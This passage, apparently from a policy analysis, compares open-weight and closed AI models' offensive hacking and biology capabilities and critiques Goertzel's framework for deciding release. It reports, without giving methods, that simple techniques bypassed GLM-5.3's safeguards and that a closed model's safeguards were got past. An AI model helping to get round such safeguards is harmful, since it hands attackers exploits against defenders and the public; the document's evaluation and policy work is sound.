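Other groups have reached similar figures. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, also matched GLM-5.2's cyber skills to Opus 4.6 in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research that used 291 hacking tasks. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Lee and Barry (2026) placed Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, on an index of cyber tests kept by the research group Epoch AI. The newest result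 is from AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and the model did about as well on three new, better protected ranges as Claude Mythos 5, which came out in June.

| Source | Open model | Lag in hacking skill |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, through most of 2025 | Several | 6–10 months |
| Lyptus Research, reported by The Decoder | Several | 5.7 months |
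| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |

AISI concludes that the gap between open and closed models has broadly held since July, so the narrowing it saw earlier in the year has not clearly continued. But open models' skills keep growing. In the Lyptus study, the length of hacking task that the best models can handle, measured by how long a human would need, has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. The best open models lag the best closed ones by the same 5.7 months, so the closed models can handle tasks twice as long. If the trend continues and the lag stays the same, open models will handle tasks about four times as long a year from now as they can today.

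An average lag can also hide a skill that open models lack completely. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs code from web pages. According to NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, where the attacker can run any code on the target, while the most capable models reached it for an average of 20 flaws.

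*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis Anthropic published in September, reported that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview only about five months earlier because it had the same ability.

### The lag in biology

AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other skills from its cyber figures, and the published evidence on biology is much thinner. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports that open models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months across all subjects since January 2026. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, CAISI measured 91.4% for GLM-5.2 and 92.9% for Mythos Preview, a difference within the margin of error. Scientific knowledge may therefore spread faster than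 hacking skill. However, both models score near the maximum on that test, which doesn't measure whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

OpenAI measured the danger more directly in August 2025, when it published the weights of gpt-oss. For *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, it trained the model to be as capable as possible at creating biological threats and at hacking, as a malicious user might. The resulting model was still weaker than o3, another OpenAI model, which the company had rated below its "High" level for biological risk. This is a sensible test for an open release because developers should assume that somebody will try to make the published model more dangerous. The finding is more than a year old and covers one model.

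Refusals offer less protection in open models, because anyone who runs such a model on their own computers can remove them altogether. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, though less often than other Chinese models.

A would-be attacker also has to do the laboratory work. In a 2025 trial, using language models did not noticeably improve novices' performance in the laboratory, and a common explanation was that such work requires hands-on experience. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found another reason in the participants' transcripts: the models frequently gave wrong advice. Models from 2026 are more accurate. If open models trail closed models by only a few months in biology too, the best open models may already give novices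 better advice than the models in that trial did.

### Goertzel's four questions

Goertzel doesn't think openness is always safer. The answer depends on the capability, and he reaches it through four questions.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Does the danger depend on scarce knowledge that a developer could withhold? | Publish the base model and withhold the scarce part | Nobody can contain the capability, so ask the next questions |
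| Will a determined attacker get the capability anyway? | Closing the model mainly reduces the number of defenders who have it | The developer is the only source, so the reliability of its gate decides |
| Does the skill help defence as much as attack, and is the harm spread over many recoverable incidents? | Publish the model and put gates on the main public services | No release choice makes the risk easy to manage |
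| If the developer is the only source, is its gate both impossible to bypass and politically stable? | Keep the model closed | Closure gives little more than an open model with gates would |

Openness suits the skill of finding software flaws better than it suits other dangerous capabilities. The skill is hard to withhold from a model that has to fix bugs, and Goertzel thinks attackers will get it anyway, if only from another open model. It also helps defenders, who can repair the flaws they find. Goertzel would therefore publish the model and add access checks to the services where most people use it. Defenders who can prove they own a codebase would pass easily, while attackers would have to set up a private copy, and Goertzel expects that most wouldn't bother. Defenders would then run the model on their own systems continuously, so the remaining attackers would face systems that defenders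 had already strengthened.

Z.ai made a similar case when it launched GLM-5.3. Baptista and Chen report that the company argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools too, and that a few closed companies should not control them. Open models have other advantages for defenders. A hospital can run one without sending confidential code to anyone, and no government order can switch off its copy.

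This case is weakest on the third question. Attackers and defenders may use the same skill, but defenders need more time and luck. A defender has to find a flaw, write a fix and get every user to install it, while an attacker needs only one machine that nobody has updated. An open release gives both sides the tool on the same day, whereas limiting access to defenders at first gives them a head start. Much of the disagreement is about how much they gain from it.

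The answers are different for engineering a pathogen. Filtering the training data can withhold some of the knowledge, but not reliably. It is less clear than in software whether attackers would get the capability anyway, because they also need materials, equipment and skill. Goertzel answers the third question with a firm no, because no amount of good use would make up for one released pathogen. He therefore concludes that neither open nor closed models make this case easy.

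Even if open and closed release are both bad choices, one may be much worse than the other. A closed biology model can refuse requests, and its developer can monitor use for suspicious patterns and admit only vetted scientists. None of these safeguards is reliable for an open model once somebody has downloaded it. Goertzel's main argument for openness is that defenders gain as much as attackers, and he accepts that this argument fails for biology. The remaining argument, that attackers will get the capability anyway, is weakest in biology.

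Goertzel also has a longer-term proposal to deal with people who download a model and run it without a gate. Developers would use cryptography to split a network across many machines, so that nobody could copy the whole model without copying nearly every machine's share. He calls this an aspiration, and it would in effect be a new kind of closed model, with many owners instead of one.

### When closure wins

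Goertzel accepts that closure is the better choice if a developer has a real monopoly on the capability and its access controls are both impossible to bypass and safe from political interference. He regards the Fable 5 episode as good evidence that these conditions don't hold in practice. Several capable open models existed, someone got past the safeguards, and a government directive then cut off access for everyone.

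The monopoly point is only partly right. The best open model in June, GLM-5.2, had hacking skills like those of a closed model from February. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on the Chrome test, which CAISI scores by how much control a model's exploits gain over the browser. Mythos Preview scored 57.2%. OpenAI had a rival to Mythos, but it was closed too, so for a few months hacking skills at that level were available only from companies that kept their weights private.

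The demand for a gate that nobody can bypass is also too strict, and Goertzel applies it only to closed models. He considers the government's demand for an unjailbreakable Fable 5 impossible to meet, yet he would prefer a closed model only if it met the same demand. Under his own proposal, anyone can avoid the gate by downloading the weights. Suppose 100 attackers want an exploit and a closed model's safeguards stop 90 of them. If those 90 have no comparable open model to turn to, the closed model has stopped attackers whom a published model might have helped, even though its gate is far from perfect.

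The political condition is harder to dismiss. In June, the government's order took the restricted version away from American defenders as well as foreign ones. A defender who depends on a closed model can lose it for reasons unrelated to safety. That risk is a reason to keep good open models available for defence, even if they are a few months behind, but not to publish the strongest model as soon as it is ready.

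### What a few months are worth

Supporters of closed models accept that closure is temporary but argue that the delay is worth having. Fasano and colleagues describe Project Glasswing as a head start in which trusted defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Anthropic sells closed models, so they have an obvious interest in a favourable judgment. They also count flaws found rather than flaws repaired on users' machines.

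The value of a head start depends on how fast defenders use it. If they fix a fraction f of the remaining serious flaws each month, the share still open after L months is (1 − f)^L. The rates below are invented, and the calculation ignores flaws in new code.

| Fixed each month | 4-month lead | 7-month lead | 10-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81% | 70% | 60% |
| 20% | 41% | 21% | 11% |
| 40% | 13% | 3% | 0.6% |

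Defenders who fix 20% a month get more from a four-month lead than slow defenders get from a ten-month one. An extra three months mainly helps organisations that already repair quickly. The lead can also be longer than the published lag. Kimi K3.1 Pro caught up with Mythos 5 about five months after Mythos 5's release, but Glasswing partners had about seven months because they had been using Mythos Preview, which was only modestly weaker on cyber tests, since April.

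Another reason for caution about open weights is that the developer cannot recall them. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 in June and then change its safeguards, but Z.ai could do neither for a copy of GLM-5.3 on somebody else's computer. AISI points out that monitoring, classifiers and bans all require control over access, and that publishing the weights gives up that control permanently. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai had protected GLM-5.3 by screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards on.

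Private use also changes what criminals can safely attempt. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe imagines criminals who manage teams of hacking agents through each stage of a break-in. The provider of a hosted model might notice this work and close the account, but no provider sees it when the criminals use a downloaded model.

The third argument for delay is that making attacks harder can stop many attackers, even if it doesn't stop the best, because most are neither rich nor patient. Goertzel relies on this argument when he predicts that most bad actors won't set up their own copy. But if a little effort or expense puts off most attackers, the greater difficulty of working without a comparable open model should put off more. It is inconsistent for him to treat difficulty as decisive for his own gate but irrelevant for a closed one.

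The cost of using an open model may also be lower than he assumes. Running one at home can be impractical. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*), which would take up about 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. But attackers can rent servers in a data centre or buy access from outside companies that host open models. At the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

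### Whether attackers really get it anyway

Goertzel asserts that determined attackers will get a dangerous capability whatever a developer does, but doesn't test the claim. For hacking, the evidence supports the weaker claim that an attacker who waits about half a year can probably download a model as good as today's best closed one. Until then, the attacker has to jailbreak the closed model, steal it, or manage with something weaker, and some will succeed. But even if attackers eventually get the capability, it doesn't follow that they would have had it on the day of release.

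The claim also depends on who counts as "determined". It is plausible for intelligence services, which can hire experts and train their own models, but doubtful if the word covers anybody who badly wants to do harm. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) reports a policy analysis that draws this distinction for biology. According to the analysis, cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker but mostly can't stop a state programme, which other states have to deter. A release decision could therefore matter a great deal for lone attackers but very little for states.

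Goertzel's second question also treats other companies' releases as fixed, although those releases are choices too. Each developer can truthfully say that a comparable model is available elsewhere, but if they all publish for that reason, each release helps make the claim true for the next developer. Some open developers have begun to delay or limit what they release. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that in August Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks to strengthen its controls, and gave selected security partners access first. According to Maier, Moonshot deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write exploits before publishing it.

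These measures look too small for the problem. Two weeks is a short time to repair widely used software. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks even with its skills reduced, and somebody with the weights could try to train the lost skill back in. Still, both companies gave up something to lower the risk, so the length of the lag depends partly on what developers decide. If the leading open developers agreed to wait six months before publishing their most dangerous models, the lag in hacking would roughly double.

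### Guardrails as a stopgap

If a capability will be widely available within months, guardrails on the first model to have it are a stopgap, and what defenders do in the meantime matters more. A US official treated keeping the model closed as a stopgap in June, telling Axios that Fable 5 had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own systems. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) concluded a year earlier that open distribution makes many standard safeguards ineffective. It recommended controlling particular high-risk capabilities instead of whole models, doing more work on defensive AI, and sharing more information about threats.

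The plan works only if repairs keep pace with attacks, and recent evidence is mixed. Open-source projects often publish the code of a fix before users receive the update. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, gave GLM-5.3 published fixes for Firefox. The model turned them into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, and the exploits would have needed only one click from a victim. Finding and fixing flaws faster doesn't help much between a fix's publication and its delivery, because every published fix gives attackers something to work from. Browser makers could shorten that gap, which is easier for a browser that updates itself than for the software in a power station.

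So many critical vulnerabilities became public in October 2026 that people began to call it "Black October". *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the people who respond to break-ins were under strain. Lambert thinks the system seems to be working, since more people and money are going into repairs, but expects the rise in vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off. The number of disclosures can't show whether the system is working, because each disclosed flaw is a danger but can now be fixed. Better evidence would be how quickly users install the fixes and how many attacks succeed before they do.

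Defenders also have to prepare for more capable models. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two closed models with their cyber safeguards off broke into a better protected simulated network in every completed run, although AISI had planted no route into it. If open models stay 4 to 7 months behind, somebody will publish one with comparable skill in the first half of 2027. This could take longer, because AISI cautioned in July that it can't predict from its figures whether open models will repeat the largest recent jumps. Organisations still fixing the flaws Mythos Preview could find in April may by then face attackers with a much stronger tool.

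The stopgap view is still sound for software, because defenders can fix specific vulnerabilities, and each one they fix stays closed to every model, whether or not its weights are public.

Defenders have much less room to catch up with a pathogen, since a vaccine made after an outbreak can't help people who have already died. Delay on its own also achieves less. Suppose publishing a capability creates a 0.1% chance of a catastrophic attack every month afterward. Postponing publication by five months avoids about half a percentage point of risk, and then the same monthly risk begins. To gain more, governments would have to use the delay to make attacks less likely or less deadly, and nobody has shown that they can do this in five months.

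Guardrails in biology may therefore have to last many years, as one of several permanent barriers. The analysis that ScholarPeer describes proposes nine layers of defence, because no single layer stops both lone attackers and states. Restricting what a model will explain is most useful against lone attackers, who are also the most likely to depend on a public model.
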